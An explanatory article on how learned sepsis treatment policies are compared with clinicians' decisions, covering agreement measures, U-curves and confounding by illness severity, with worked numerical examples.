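# Comparing learned treatment policies with clinicians' decisions, by illness severity and survival

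## What is a learned treatment policy, and how is its agreement with clinicians measured?

A learned treatment policy is a rule that recommends a treatment based on a patient's recorded condition. A computer works out the rule from past patient records. Researchers have built many such rules for intensive care, where staff and monitors record a patient's condition around the clock and there is little trial evidence for everyday decisions. Liu, See and colleagues (2020) report in *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care* that only 9% of intensive care recommendations rest on randomised trials. They found 21 studies of learned policies from 2010 to 2019, 16 of them on drug doses.

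A learned treatment policy that has never been used on patients has no outcomes to evaluate, so researchers compare its recommendations with what clinicians did for the patients in the records. Some hope the two will agree for patients who survived and differ for patients who died, at each level of severity. What such a pattern could show depends partly on how they measure agreement, and the usual measures can give conflicting results.

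### A decision every four hours

Sepsis is a severe infection that leads to life-threatening organ dysfunction. For example, a woman in intensive care may have pneumonia and falling blood pressure. Her clinicians can give her intravenous fluid, which may restore blood flow but can overload her. They can also start a vasopressor, a drug that tightens the blood vessels to support her blood pressure but has its own risks. The right amount of each is uncertain and changes with her condition.

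Most researchers divide a patient's stay into four-hour steps and treat each step as one decision. Of the 13 earlier sepsis studies listed in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025), ten used only four-hour steps. The convention comes from the AI Clinician, the sepsis policy presented in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018).

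At the start of each step, the woman's state is whatever the records hold about her condition, such as her age, blood pressure, kidney function and lactate (a blood marker that rises when tissues run short of oxygen). *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues, 2017) used 48 such measurements directly. Komorowski and colleagues also started from 48, but sorted the records into 750 clusters and treated everyone in a cluster as being in the same state.

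The action is the total volume of fluid and the highest dose of vasopressor the patient receives over the next four hours. Both teams split each drug into five levels, with 0 for none and 1 to 4 for the four quarters of the non-zero doses in their data. This gives a 5 by 5 grid of 25 possible actions. Sun and Tang kept the grid but chose boundaries for their clinical relevance, and the two sets of boundaries differ widely for fluids.

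| Level | Fluid, Komorowski and colleagues (mL per 4 h) | Fluid, Sun and Tang (mL per 4 h) | Vasopressor, Komorowski and colleagues (µg/kg/min) | Vasopressor, Sun and Tang (µg/kg/min) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none | none | none |
| 1 | 1–50 | under 500 | 0.001–0.08 | under 0.08 |
| 2 | 50–180 | 500–1,000 | 0.08–0.22 | 0.08–0.20 |
| 3 | 180–530 | 1,000–2,000 | 0.22–0.45 | 0.20–0.45 |
| 4 | over 530 | 2,000 or more | over 0.45 | 0.45 or more |

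The reward is the score that the learning procedure tries to maximise. In the AI Clinician, it is +100 at the end of the record if the patient survives and –100 if not, with no intermediate rewards. A discount factor of 0.99 per step reduces the value of later rewards, so for a patient with 18 decisions ahead (72 hours), survival is worth about 84 points at the first decision. Raghu and colleagues used +15 and –15, and added smaller rewards along the way for falls in organ failure and lactate and smaller penalties for rises. In a reply to critics, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) defended basing the reward only on survival, because treatment that pushes blood pressure or urine output toward a target can leave patients worse off later.

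A policy assigns an action to every state, or a probability to every action in every state. Liu and colleagues liken it to a clinical protocol that can use more details about the individual patient. For the woman with pneumonia, the recommendation might be level 2 fluid and level 1 vasopressor, with a new decision in four hours.

### Learning without treating anyone

Most of this work uses reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a program normally learns by trial and error. It tries an action, receives a reward and adjusts. Experimenting on septic patients this way would be unacceptable, so offline reinforcement learning works from a fixed set of records instead. It relies on clinicians having treated similar patients in different ways.

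For the AI Clinician, Komorowski and colleagues took 80% of 17,083 admissions to a Boston teaching hospital and counted, for every state and action, where patients were four hours later. They dropped any transition that occurred fewer than five times. The counts yield T(s′ | s, a), the estimated chance of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, and from that comes the value of each action:

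Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) × [R(s′) + γV(s′)]

The sum runs over all possible next states. R is the reward, γ is the discount factor, and V(s′) is the expected return from the next state onward under the policy. The program starts with a random policy, calculates these values, and switches each state to its highest-valued action. It repeats the last two steps until the policy stops changing.

The records contain the outcome of the treatment the woman had, and never of the other 24. Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, describe the tension that follows. A policy that imitates clinicians stays close to the evidence but ignores outcomes, so it can only reproduce current practice. A policy that chases the highest estimated value drifts toward treatments that clinicians rarely gave to comparable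 patients, where the estimate is an extrapolation. (Estimating from old records how patients would fare under a new policy, or off-policy evaluation, is a hard problem in itself.)

Dropping rare transitions limits the drift but doesn't eliminate it. In the 2019 reply, Komorowski and colleagues reported that more than 5% of clinicians had chosen the recommended action in 513 of the 750 states. In the other 237, therefore, at most 5% had, so agreement there is bound to be low.

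Researchers also have to estimate a clinician policy, which is the probability that clinicians would choose each treatment given the patient's recorded condition. They need this estimate because several measures of agreement require probabilities, while a record contains only one action per patient per step. For each moment in a patient's stay, Sun and Tang found the most similar moments in the data and calculated the share in which clinicians chose each action. If clinicians withheld vasopressors in 80 of the 100 moments most like the woman's, the clinician policy withholds them from her with probability 0.8. No actual clinician follows this policy, because it combines the decisions of many. If two doctors would each treat her without hesitation, but differently, the policy gives both treatments some probability, as if a single doctor were undecided. Sun and Tang also note that the field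 has no accepted standard for judging how good such an estimate is.

### Counting agreement

A policy agrees with a clinician at a decision point when it recommends the treatment the clinician gave. Divergence is systematic disagreement across a group of patients or decisions. The simplest measure of agreement is the exact match rate, the share of decision points at which the policy and the clinician choose the same action.

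Whether two doses count as a match depends heavily on the grid. Suppose a patient received 40 mL of fluid and the policy would have given 400 mL. Both doses fall in level 1 on the boundaries that Sun and Tang used, so they match, but they are two levels apart on the boundaries that Komorowski and colleagues used. Match rates from the two studies are therefore not comparable, although both grids have 25 actions. The grids also don't capture timing within a step, so half a litre given in twenty minutes is the same action as half a litre given over four hours.

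A match can also come about by chance. Suppose clinicians withhold vasopressors at 80% of decision points and the policy does too, with no relation between the two. They both withhold 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time and both give the drug 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. That is a 68% match from a policy that has learned nothing about which patients need the drug. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed match – chance match) / (1 – chance match)

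If a policy matches clinicians on 78% of decisions and 68% would match by chance, the agreement corrected for chance is (0.78 – 0.68) / (1 – 0.68), or about 0.31, which is less than a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

Komorowski and colleagues tested the AI Clinician on a second database of 79,073 admissions and found that patients received a dose very close to the recommended one 58% of the time for vasopressors and 36% of the time for fluids. Patients in that database were on vasopressors 17% of the time, and the policy would have given them vasopressors 30% of the time. If the two sets of decisions were unrelated, both would withhold the drug 0.83 × 0.70 = 58% of the time. The 58% agreement on its own is therefore not evidence that the policy matched clinicians more often than chance would predict. It does not prove that the agreement was mere chance either, because the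 published totals do not separate shared decisions to withhold from shared doses.

Chance agreement is a bigger problem for comparisons by severity because it changes with severity. In *Smart Imitator*, a study of policies that learn from imperfect clinical decisions, clinicians mostly gave no drug or fluids alone at low and medium severity, and used vasopressors more as severity rose. The shift was less marked in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026), where clinicians' actions clustered at low intensity in every severity group. If policy and clinicians each withhold vasopressors 95% of the time in mild illness, they will agree about 90% of the time by chance alone. If each withholds them 40% of the time among the sickest, chance agreement is 52%. Raw agreement would drop by nearly 40 points between the two groups even though the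 policy matched clinicians only by chance in both.

Kappa can be zero even when a policy treats the same proportion of patients as clinicians do. If clinicians withhold vasopressors from 80% of patients with identical records, a policy that withholds them from 80% at random will match the clinicians 68% of the time. That is the agreement expected by chance, so kappa is zero. Kappa measures whether the policy's advice changes when the clinicians' choices do, and identical records contain nothing that would let the policy tell which patients the clinicians treated.

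Match rates also treat small and large dose differences alike, so researchers also measure the distance between doses. Signed gaps can cancel out when averaged. If the woman gets 0.1 µg/kg/min less than the policy recommends for twelve hours and 0.1 more for the next twelve, her average gap is zero. Komorowski and colleagues averaged each patient's signed gaps this way, then plotted mortality against the averages. Later authors call this plot a U-curve.

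Absolute differences between the policy's dose and the clinician's don't cancel out when averaged, but they need a scale. In *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care*, a study of pain relief rather than sepsis, Romero-Hernández and Camara (2026) divided each difference by the largest recorded dose of the drug and subtracted the average from 1. This score favors policies that give low doses. If the largest dose is 1.0 and the typical dose is 0.1, a policy that never gives the drug still scores around 0.9. Both of their policies agreed closely with clinicians on average. However, closer agreement with the policy trained only to reduce pain was associated with higher mortality (a rank correlation of 0.119), while closer agreement with the policy trained to reduce both pain and deaths was associated with lower mortality (–0.316). These associations are modest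 and don't establish cause. The two policies differed mainly in how they treated patients with many other illnesses, a difference that the average agreement scores hide.

When a policy recommends doses of two drugs, researchers also have to decide how to combine the gaps between its doses and the clinician's. The sepsis study *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* uses one standardised distance for both drugs. This is convenient, but a policy that recommends more fluid and less vasopressor than the clinician gave can then score the same as one that recommends the reverse.

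The remaining measures use probabilities. One is the average probability that the policy gives to the action the clinician took, so a policy gets credit for rating the clinician's choice a close second. Many policies recommend a single action with certainty, and researchers manually assign some probability to other actions before evaluating them. Komorowski and colleagues put 99% on the recommended action and spread 1% over the rest. Sun and Tang put 90% on it and distributed the other 10% according to the clinician policy. Part of the apparent agreement with clinicians under Sun and Tang's method therefore comes from the clinician policy itself.

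Kullback–Leibler divergence compares the two full sets of probabilities. With p for the clinician policy and q for the learned one, it is

D = Σ p(a) × ln[p(a) / q(a)]

summed over all actions and, usually, averaged over states. It is zero when the two are identical. Return to the woman's state, where clinicians withhold vasopressors with probability 0.8. A policy that withholds them with probability 0.7 has a divergence of 0.026. At 0.99 the figure is 0.43, and a policy that rules vasopressors out altogether has an infinite divergence, because clinicians do sometimes give them. All three policies have withholding as their first choice, so all three have the same exact match rate of 80%. The measure is lopsided, too: swapping p and q changes the result. And it inherits every error in the estimated clinician policy, above all for rare treatments.

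Different measures of agreement can rank policies in opposite orders. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (Wanjari, 2026) compared two sepsis policies on the same records. One matched clinicians' actions 68.7% of the time and the other 64.2%, but the second had the lower Kullback–Leibler divergence (0.0052 against 0.0057). The difference in divergence is tiny and might not be replicated. Still, a claim that one policy is "closer to clinicians" means little unless the measure is named.

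### Severity and the SOFA score

These studies usually measure illness severity with the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), which grades six systems (lungs, circulation, liver, blood clotting, kidneys and nervous system) from 0 to 4 each, for a total of 0 to 24. According to *The SOFA score*, a review of its development, the clinicians who designed it after a 1994 consensus meeting wanted to describe organ failure over time, not to predict death, though they accepted that any such score would correlate with mortality.

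Researchers then divide the scale into low, medium and high bands. Raghu and colleagues used under 5, 5 to 15, and over 15. These limits aren't part of the score itself, and they differ between studies, so a "high" patient in one may be a "medium" patient in another. The bands also contain very unequal numbers of patients. In the AI Clinician's development data, the average initial score was 7.2, with a standard deviation of 3.2, so scores over 15 are rare. The middle band groups patients who score 5 with patients who score 15, whose prospects are much worse.

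Sorting patients by SOFA also sorts them partly by the treatment under comparison. The score's circulation component goes up with the dose of vasopressor, so the woman with pneumonia can move into a higher band because her doctors started the drug.

*Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score* (2025) revised the score, with new thresholds and current organ-support treatments. The new version is slightly better at separating patients who die from those who survive: the chance that a patient who died had a higher score than one who survived is 0.79, up from 0.77, according to *Patient-level reclassification and discordance between SOFA and SOFA-2*. Each organ still scores 0 to 4, but the clinicians' guide *Using the SOFA 2.0 score* notes that the distribution of scores has shifted, particularly for lungs, circulation and kidneys. A limit of 15 may therefore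 not pick out the same patients on the new scale as on the old one.

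## Why look for agreement in survivors and disagreement in patients who died?

A policy that only imitates clinicians cannot improve on their results. But a policy that had nothing in common with their practice would be hard to believe, because most patients with sepsis survive. In the AI Clinician's Boston records, 81% were alive 90 days after admission to intensive care. A useful policy should therefore agree with clinicians when their treatment works and differ when it doesn't. Researchers can't directly observe whether a treatment worked, so they use survival as a stand-in.

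The approach is appealing largely because clinicians differ so widely. Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017), in *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment*, point out that clinicians vary the amount and type of fluid, the timing and dose of vasopressors, and the use of steroids. If clinicians treat similar patients in two ways and one is better, the records already contain the better treatment, and the policy only has to pick it out. In their 2019 reply, Komorowski and colleagues similarly described their goal as narrowing a very wide range of practice to a more rational set of choices.

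Suppose 100 patients are in the same state, and clinicians give half of them treatment A and the other half treatment B. A is better, since 10% of patients die with A and 20% die with B. A policy that has learned this recommends A for everyone.

| | Survived | Died | Mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician gave A (agreement) | 45 | 5 | 10% |
| Clinician gave B (disagreement) | 40 | 10 | 20% |
| Share in agreement | 53% | 33% | |

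So a better policy does agree with the treatment of survivors more often than with the treatment of patients who died, but the difference is modest. It still disagrees with the treatment of nearly half the survivors, because most patients who get the worse treatment live anyway, and it agrees with the treatment of a third of those who died, because the better treatment doesn't save everyone.

Comparing the rows of this table shows lower mortality when clinicians and the policy agreed, and comparing the columns shows more agreement among survivors. These findings are equivalent, because each holds exactly when 45 × 10 is larger than 40 × 5. The early sepsis studies compared rows. Some later ones compare columns, which uses the same information and so is not a new test.

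### Building a U-curve

The row comparison goes back at least to the same 2017 paper by Raghu and colleagues. They trained their policies on 80% of 17,898 patients and kept the rest for testing. For each drug, they then built a plot from the test patients:

1. At each four-hour step, take the difference between the dose the policy recommends and the dose the clinician gave.
2. Label the step according to whether the patient eventually died in hospital.
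3. Sort all the steps into bins by the size and direction of the difference, with matching doses at zero.
4. In each bin, calculate the share of steps that belong to patients who died.
5. Plot that share against the difference.

If 10% of the steps in the zero bin belong to patients who died, and the share rises to 18% and then 25% as the gap between the doses grows in either direction, the plot is U-shaped.

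The label in step 2 covers the whole stay. If the woman with pneumonia dies after 72 hours, all 18 of her decisions are labeled as ending in death, including any where her treatment was ideal. She also contributes 18 points to the plot, while a patient who died within a day contributes about six. The height of the curve is therefore a share of decisions rather than patients.

Raghu and colleagues tested two policies, one trained on the patients' measurements and the other on a compressed version of them. Both looked useful for vasopressors. For fluids, mortality dipped clearly where the first policy's doses matched the physicians', but it fell as the second policy's doses moved away from the physicians'. They took a dip where doses matched as a sign that a policy was valid, and concluded that the second policy was weaker on fluids. They did not reconcile this with their separate estimate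 of overall mortality, which favored the second policy, at 11.2% against 12.8% for the first and 13.9% for physicians.

The failure on fluids shows that a policy can fail the test, which counts in the method's favor in one respect. One of the two sedation policies that Romero-Hernández and Camara compared failed a similar test. But a test is informative only if bad policies tend to fail it, and *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) warns that random treatment, or no treatment, can produce a similar U-curve.

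Later in 2017, Raghu and colleagues divided the plots by severity. For SOFA scores between 5 and 15, mortality was lowest where clinicians' doses matched the policy's, but not for scores above 15. Below 5, the plot was uninformative because few patients died and mortality hardly varied with the dose. They proposed using such comparisons to decide which patients a policy could be trusted to treat, but did not yet separate survivors from patients who died.

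### The AI Clinician

Komorowski and colleagues brought the U-curve to a much wider medical audience in 2018. They built 500 versions of their policy, each from a different clustering of the Boston records, and kept the one with the highest lower confidence limit on its estimated value. Different clusterings can produce very different policies. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) learned a sepsis policy from 100 clusters, then repeated the process four times with different random starting points. The new policies chose the same treatment as the first only 26% of the time. A policy can therefore disagree with clinicians because of an arbitrary choice in the analysis as well as because of something it has learned about treatment.

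The AI Clinician's developers also tried to exclude patients whose treatment had been withdrawn as futile, because decisions about them no longer aimed at survival. They did this by excluding patients who were taken off vasopressors and then died within 24 hours of the end of the recorded data.

In a test on records from 128 other hospitals, mortality was lowest among patients whose doses were close to those the chosen policy recommended, and it rose as the gap widened in either direction, for both drugs. The plot used one average gap per patient, so long and short stays counted equally. If each step were a separate point, longer stays would count for more.

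In 75% of the cases where vasopressor doses differed, clinicians had given less than the policy recommended. Among patients who received less, the median shortfall was 0.13 µg/kg/min. Clinicians gave more fluid than recommended about as often as they gave less, though the policy recommended less on average. These differences led to the hypothesis that some patients would do better with more vasopressor and less fluid. Komorowski and colleagues noted that other clinical research had suggested the same.

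Komorowski and colleagues put the policy's value at 84.5 and the clinicians' at 56.9, on a scale from –100 to 100. They claimed that the policy's treatment choices were reliably better on average, but also said that it needed prospective trials. In the 2019 reply, they called the work a proof of concept and wrote that it was "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device.

Researchers have since used the same reasoning outside sepsis. *DeepEN* (2025), a study of tube feeding in intensive care, found that mortality was lowest when the policy and clinicians gave similar amounts of calories, protein and water. It interprets this as the policy agreeing with clinicians in lower-risk situations and diverging from them where mortality is higher, but acknowledges that old records cannot establish cause.

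### Six treatments, by severity and survival

Tan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Multi-Organ Disease Care*, stated the hope in full. They used records of 30,440 sepsis patients, 4,948 of whom died, from MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the Boston database. They trained their policy on three quarters of these patients and tested it on the rest, then on 4,390 patients from Amsterdam, 961 of whom died.

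Tan and colleagues' policy covers six treatments: fluids, vasopressors, anaesthetics, pain relief, diuretics (drugs that make the body shed fluid) and dialysis. The first five each have five levels and dialysis is on or off, which gives 6,250 combinations, so they divided the work among several linked programs. One selects what to treat (the nervous system, the circulation, the kidneys, a combination of these or nothing), and others select the treatments and doses.

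They wanted the policy to agree with the care survivors received and differ from the care given to patients who died. In their view, that would indicate a robust policy that adapts to the patient. They did not expect the policy to match clinicians exactly, and did not think it should, because clinicians often make suboptimal decisions when a disease is complex and the right treatment is uncertain.

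To look for this pattern, Tan and colleagues split patients into low, medium and high SOFA bands, and split each band into survivors and patients who died. In each of the six groups, they calculated the correlation between every pair of treatments, once for the clinicians and once for the policy. A high correlation between fluids and vasopressors, for example, means that patients who get a lot of one tend to get a lot of the other. They report that the policy reproduced the clinicians' combinations closely among survivors at every level of severity, and less closely among patients who died. They concluded that the policy had learned to recognise effective combinations and avoid poor ones.

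These correlations measure how treatments are combined, but not whether the policy and the clinician agreed about a patient. If clinicians give one patient both fluids and vasopressors and another patient neither, and the policy recommends the reverse, the two treatments are perfectly correlated in both sets of decisions, even though the policy disagreed with the clinicians about every dose. Part of the resemblance also comes from the policy's design, because clinicians rarely give diuretics and dialysis together, and Tan and colleagues designed the policy so that it can never recommend both.

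They also drew dose-difference plots. Their policy came closest to the desired V shape across the six treatments, while a policy learned by a single program did not produce that shape for any of them.

### Where the 9.95% comes from

Tan and colleagues estimated that mortality under their policy would be 9.95%, compared with 16.27% under clinicians. No patients were treated under the policy, so they calculated the 9.95% figure in two stages.

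The first stage estimates the policy's average return, meaning the total reward it would collect per patient. It does so by giving more weight to patients whose treatment resembled the policy's recommendations. Gottesman and colleagues give the basic formula for the weight of one patient's record:

w = Π [q(aₜ | sₜ) / p(aₜ | sₜ)]

Here q is the probability that the policy would choose the treatment given at step t, p is the probability that clinicians would, and the weight is the product of q/p over all the steps. Suppose a patient had two decisions, and clinicians chose each treatment with probability 0.5. If the policy would have chosen each with probability 0.9, the weight is 1.8 × 1.8 = 3.24. If it would have chosen each with probability 0.1, the weight is 0.04, and the patient barely affects the estimate. Tan and colleagues used a refined version, which weights each reward only by the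 decisions made up to that point and divides by the total weight.

The second stage converts the return into a death rate, using a method much like one Raghu and colleagues used in 2017. Tan and colleagues sorted patients' records into bins by expected return under the clinicians' treatment and calculated the mortality in each bin. Mortality generally falls along the resulting curve as returns rise. Tan and colleagues then read off the mortality at the policy's estimated return.

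| Data | Return, clinicians | Return, policy | Mortality, clinicians | Estimated mortality, policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston (MIMIC-IV) | 9.08 | 21.73 | 16.27% | 9.95% |
| Amsterdam | 7.74 | 12.95 | 21.89% | 17.34% |

The policy comes out ahead in both places, although the estimated relative reduction in deaths shrinks from 39% in Boston to 21% in Amsterdam.

The weak point of the 9.95% estimate is the conversion from expected return to mortality. The figure is in effect the death rate of patients whom clinicians treated and whose expected return was about 21.73. But expected return depends on the patient's condition as well as the treatment, and a patient nearly ready to leave intensive care has a high return whatever the next dose is. The estimate assumes that if better treatment raised a sicker patient's return to 21.73, that patient would be as likely to die as patients already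 at that level. The published margin of ±0.33 percentage points does not include uncertainty about this assumption.

### Scoring agreement among survivors only

Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *MEDR*, used a separate score for how often a policy agreed with clinicians' treatment of survivors. They reasoned that a policy with high agreement has probably learned safe and effective behavior from successful examples. Their method, medR, uses a language model to write the reward function from which a policy learns. They tested it on ventilator settings, dialysis and sepsis, using one-hour steps and 7,501 patients for sepsis.

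These are the results for their highest-scoring sepsis policy:

| Exact match with clinicians | Survivors | All patients |
|---|---|---|
| Fluids and vasopressors together | 27.70% | 26.02% |
| Fluids alone | 33.75% | 32.22% |
| Vasopressors alone | 78.47% | 76.46% |

A high match rate is easy to reach for a drug that clinicians usually withhold, so the gap between 78% for vasopressors and 28% for joint doses is less impressive than it looks. A joint match also requires both drugs to match. If matches on the two drugs were unrelated, they would coincide 0.34 × 0.78 = 27% of the time, close to the observed 28%.

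For joint doses, agreement is less than two percentage points higher among survivors than among all patients. The difference between survivors and patients who died is larger, because survivors make up most of the "all patients" group. If, for example, a fifth of the decisions concerned patients who died, agreement among those patients would have to be about 19% to bring the overall figure down to 26%. A difference of that size would fit the hoped-for pattern, but it could also arise because patients who died were sicker and received more varied doses, which are harder to match by chance.

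A high score among survivors isn't enough to show that a policy is better than clinicians, since a policy that copied them in every case would score 100%. Policies with nearly the same score can also have very different estimated values. A policy trained on a reward function that a language model wrote without medR's structure matched survivors' joint doses 27.63% of the time, almost the same as medR's 27.70%. But Xu and colleagues estimated that policy's value at –28.68 and medR's at –12.37, where higher is better.

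They also give the main objection to using survival as a guide, which is that a robust patient may survive poor care and a very sick one may die despite the best care. They raise this as a reason not to train policies on mortality alone, but it applies equally to their score, because the score may credit the policy for matching poor treatments that patients survived.

*Smart Imitator* also criticizes earlier methods that treated every decision in a survivor's stay as good and every decision in a fatal stay as bad. These methods can count the same treatment for the same condition as right in one patient and wrong in another, only because one survived and the other died. The study instead identifies decisions that had immediate bad effects when a better option was evident. This avoids judging a decision by an outcome that may have come days later, but it relies on the short-term effect being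 a good guide to the quality of the decision.

The work of Tan and colleagues, medR and *Smart Imitator* came from overlapping teams at the National University of Singapore, so the teams' shared interest in agreement with successful care is not independent support for looking for such agreement.

### What the pattern would have to imply

In the example of treatments A and B, A was better by assumption. But the same table could come from two equally good treatments if clinicians tended to give B to patients who were already more likely to die, for reasons missing from the recorded state. The policy would still agree more often with the care of survivors, but following it would not improve survival.

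A policy improves on clinicians at a given decision if, for patients in state s,

P(survive if given the policy's treatment | s) > Σ p(a | s) × P(survive if given a | s)

with later care held the same. The sum on the right is the average chance of survival under the clinicians' mix of treatments. Each probability concerns what would happen if all the patients in that state received a particular treatment. The records contain only what happened to the patients who did receive it. The two are equal only if those patients had the same prospects beforehand as everyone else in the state.

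Dividing patients by SOFA score brings the groups closer to this condition, but patients in the same band can still differ greatly. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* goes further and uses regression to adjust for differences between patients before relating agreement to outcomes. Closer agreement with its policy was associated with better recovery and less intensive treatment, although the policy did only about as well on mortality as policies trained directly on outcomes. The study still describes these results as observational, because regression can adjust only for differences that the records contain.

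The formula also applies to survivors whose treatment the policy would have changed. The example has 40 such survivors, compared with 10 patients who died after receiving B, and changing the survivors' treatment could have harmed some of them. The pattern is therefore evidence of quality only if it implies that, among patients with the same prospects before the decision, the policy's treatment would have prevented more deaths among those who died than it would have caused among those who survived.

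## Does lower mortality under agreement show that the policy is right?

Lower mortality under agreement does not show that a policy is right, because policies that nobody would defend can produce it too. Gottesman and colleagues demonstrated this with U-curves, using the records of 19,275 sepsis patients from the Boston database. (Komorowski, Celi and Faisal, who also worked on the AI Clinician, were among them.)

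They first learned a policy from the records and plotted mortality against the gap between its doses and the clinicians'. For both drugs the plot had the familiar U shape, with the lowest mortality where the doses matched. They then drew the same plot for two other policies, one that never gives treatment and one that picks one of the 25 actions at random for every patient. Both also produced U-curves, and for vasopressors the three curves were indistinguishable.

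### Why bad policies produce a U-curve

For a policy that never treats, the gap at each step is the dose the clinician gave, so the plot shows mortality against dose. Mortality rises with dose because clinicians give more of both drugs to sicker patients, who are more likely to die. This mixing of the effects of treatment and illness is called confounding by severity. Patients who receive no vasopressor are mostly patients whose blood pressure is adequate without it. Most of them live, and each counts as a case of agreement with the never-treat policy.

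The random policy produces a U-curve because of how researchers divide doses into levels. Levels 1 to 4 are quarters of the non-zero doses. Most doses are small and a few are very large, so the typical doses in levels 1 to 3 are all close to zero compared with the largest doses. For a patient whose clinician gave 2,000 mL of fluid, the gap is 2,000 mL if the policy recommends nothing, 1,970 mL if it recommends 30 mL (level 1), 1,900 mL if it recommends 100 mL (level 2) and 1,650 mL if it recommends 350 mL (level 3). All four gaps are far from zero on the same side of the plot. A random policy chooses one of these four levels 80% of the time, so for most decisions the gap is again roughly the dose the clinician gave. The same is true of the learned policy, except where it recommends the highest level.

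None of this makes the learned policy a bad one. But its plot would have looked much the same if it had been.

Gottesman and colleagues considered using levels of equal width and a narrower range of doses. Nearly all decisions would then fall into the lowest few levels, leaving very little data on the most severe patients. They recommend avoiding such plots and asking expert clinicians whether the policy's advice makes sense.

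Never treating is worth comparing with a learned policy, because learned policies can come close to it. In *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021), the learned fluid policy was more similar to a policy of no intervention than to the clinicians' own, because it avoided large volumes in patients who were not in shock. The study's estimated values for never intervening and for the clinicians' care were also similar, with no significant difference between them.

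### A drug that does nothing

A simple example shows how large confounding by severity can be. Suppose a drug has no effect on survival. Of 1,000 patients, 800 are mildly ill and 5% of them die, while 200 are severely ill and 40% of them die. Clinicians withhold the drug from 90% of the mildly ill patients and 20% of the severely ill ones. The policy always withholds it, so it agrees with the clinicians whenever they withhold it.

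| | Agreement (drug withheld) | Deaths | Disagreement (drug given) | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 720 | 36 | 80 | 4 |
| Severe | 40 | 16 | 160 | 64 |
| All | 760 | 52 | 240 | 68 |
| Mortality | | 6.8% | | 28.3% |

The drug does nothing, yet mortality is four times as high under disagreement because 95% of patients in the agreement group are mildly ill, compared with a third of those in the disagreement group. The policy also agrees with the treatment of 80.5% of survivors (708 of 880) but only 43.3% of patients who died (52 of 120). This 37-percentage-point gap is bigger than the 20-point gap in the earlier example of treatments A and B, where the policy had found a treatment that halved mortality.

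A policy that always gives the drug would get the opposite result, with 28.3% mortality under agreement and 6.8% under disagreement. It would fail the test that the first policy passed, even though 12% of patients would die under either policy. In this example, neither passing nor failing the test shows whether a policy would lower mortality.

A harmful policy can also show lower mortality under agreement. Suppose the drug does help severe patients, so that 40% of them die with it and 60% without it. Now 24 of the 40 untreated severe patients die instead of 16, and mortality under agreement with the policy of never treating rises to 7.9%, still far below the 28.3% under disagreement. But if clinicians followed the policy for everyone, 160 of the 1,000 patients would die, compared with 128 under the clinicians' own decisions.

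Splitting the patients by severity solves the problem in both versions of the example. Where the drug does nothing, mortality is 5% in the mild group and 40% in the severe group, whether or not the policy agrees with the treatment given. The policy agrees with the treatment of 90% of mild patients and 20% of severe patients, among both survivors and those who died. Where the drug helps, the split reveals the policy's harm, since mortality among severe patients is 60% under agreement and 40% under disagreement. Comparing patients within severity bands is therefore better than using a single U-curve, as long as the patients in each band had similar prospects before treatment.

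### When patients in the same band differ

Suppose instead that the drug still has no effect, but the severe group consists of two halves that the severity score does not distinguish. One half has a mortality of 20%, and clinicians withhold the drug from 35% of its patients. The other has a mortality of 60%, and clinicians withhold the drug from only 5% of its patients. The clinicians may be reacting to something they can see at the bedside, such as how fast a patient is getting worse.

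| Severe patients | Agreement (drug withheld) | Deaths | Disagreement (drug given) | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better half | 35 | 7 | 65 | 13 |
| Worse half | 5 | 3 | 95 | 57 |
| Whole band | 40 | 10 | 160 | 70 |
| Mortality | | 25% | | 43.75% |

The band as a whole still has 200 patients, of whom 80 die, and clinicians still withhold the drug from 40. But mortality is now 25% under agreement and 43.75% under disagreement, and the policy agrees with the treatment of 25% of the survivors and 12.5% of the patients who died. A researcher who compared the groups by severity and survival would find no gap among mild patients and a clear one among severe patients. Hidden differences among the severe patients produce this gap, but the researcher could naturally conclude that clinicians overtreat the sickest patients and that the policy's recommendations reflect this. If the mild patients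 had similar hidden differences, the gap would appear at every level of severity.

The misleading gap appears only if the two halves differ in mortality and clinicians treat them differently. If clinicians had withheld the drug from 20% of each half, mortality in the band would be 40% under both agreement and disagreement. But clinicians treat patients according to how sick they look, so a hidden difference in prognosis is likely to come with a difference in treatment.

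Patients can still differ a lot in these ways within a band as wide as SOFA 5 to 15, which Raghu and colleagues used. Even the same SOFA score can come from failing lungs and kidneys in one patient and milder trouble in all six organ systems in another. Narrower bands help, but they contain fewer patients and cannot separate them by something nobody recorded. Gottesman and colleagues point out that no statistical test can verify that the data contain every confounder. Researchers have to rely on clinical knowledge to judge whether the records cover what clinicians were reacting to.

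### Survival given agreement, and agreement given survival

Two different probabilities are easy to mix up here. One is the chance that a patient survived, given that the policy agreed with the clinician. In the original example, this is 708 out of 760, or 93.2%. The other is the chance that the policy agreed, given that the patient survived, which is 708 out of 880, or 80.5%. Bayes' rule connects them:

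P(survived | agreement) = P(agreement | survived) × P(survived) / P(agreement)

With the numbers from the example, this is 0.805 × 0.88 / 0.76 = 0.932. The two can differ much more. In the severe band with the hidden halves, 75% of patients survived when the policy agreed with their treatment, but it agreed with the treatment of only 25% of survivors.

The probability that matters for patients is a third one, the chance of survival if clinicians followed the policy for everyone. In the example, it is 88%.

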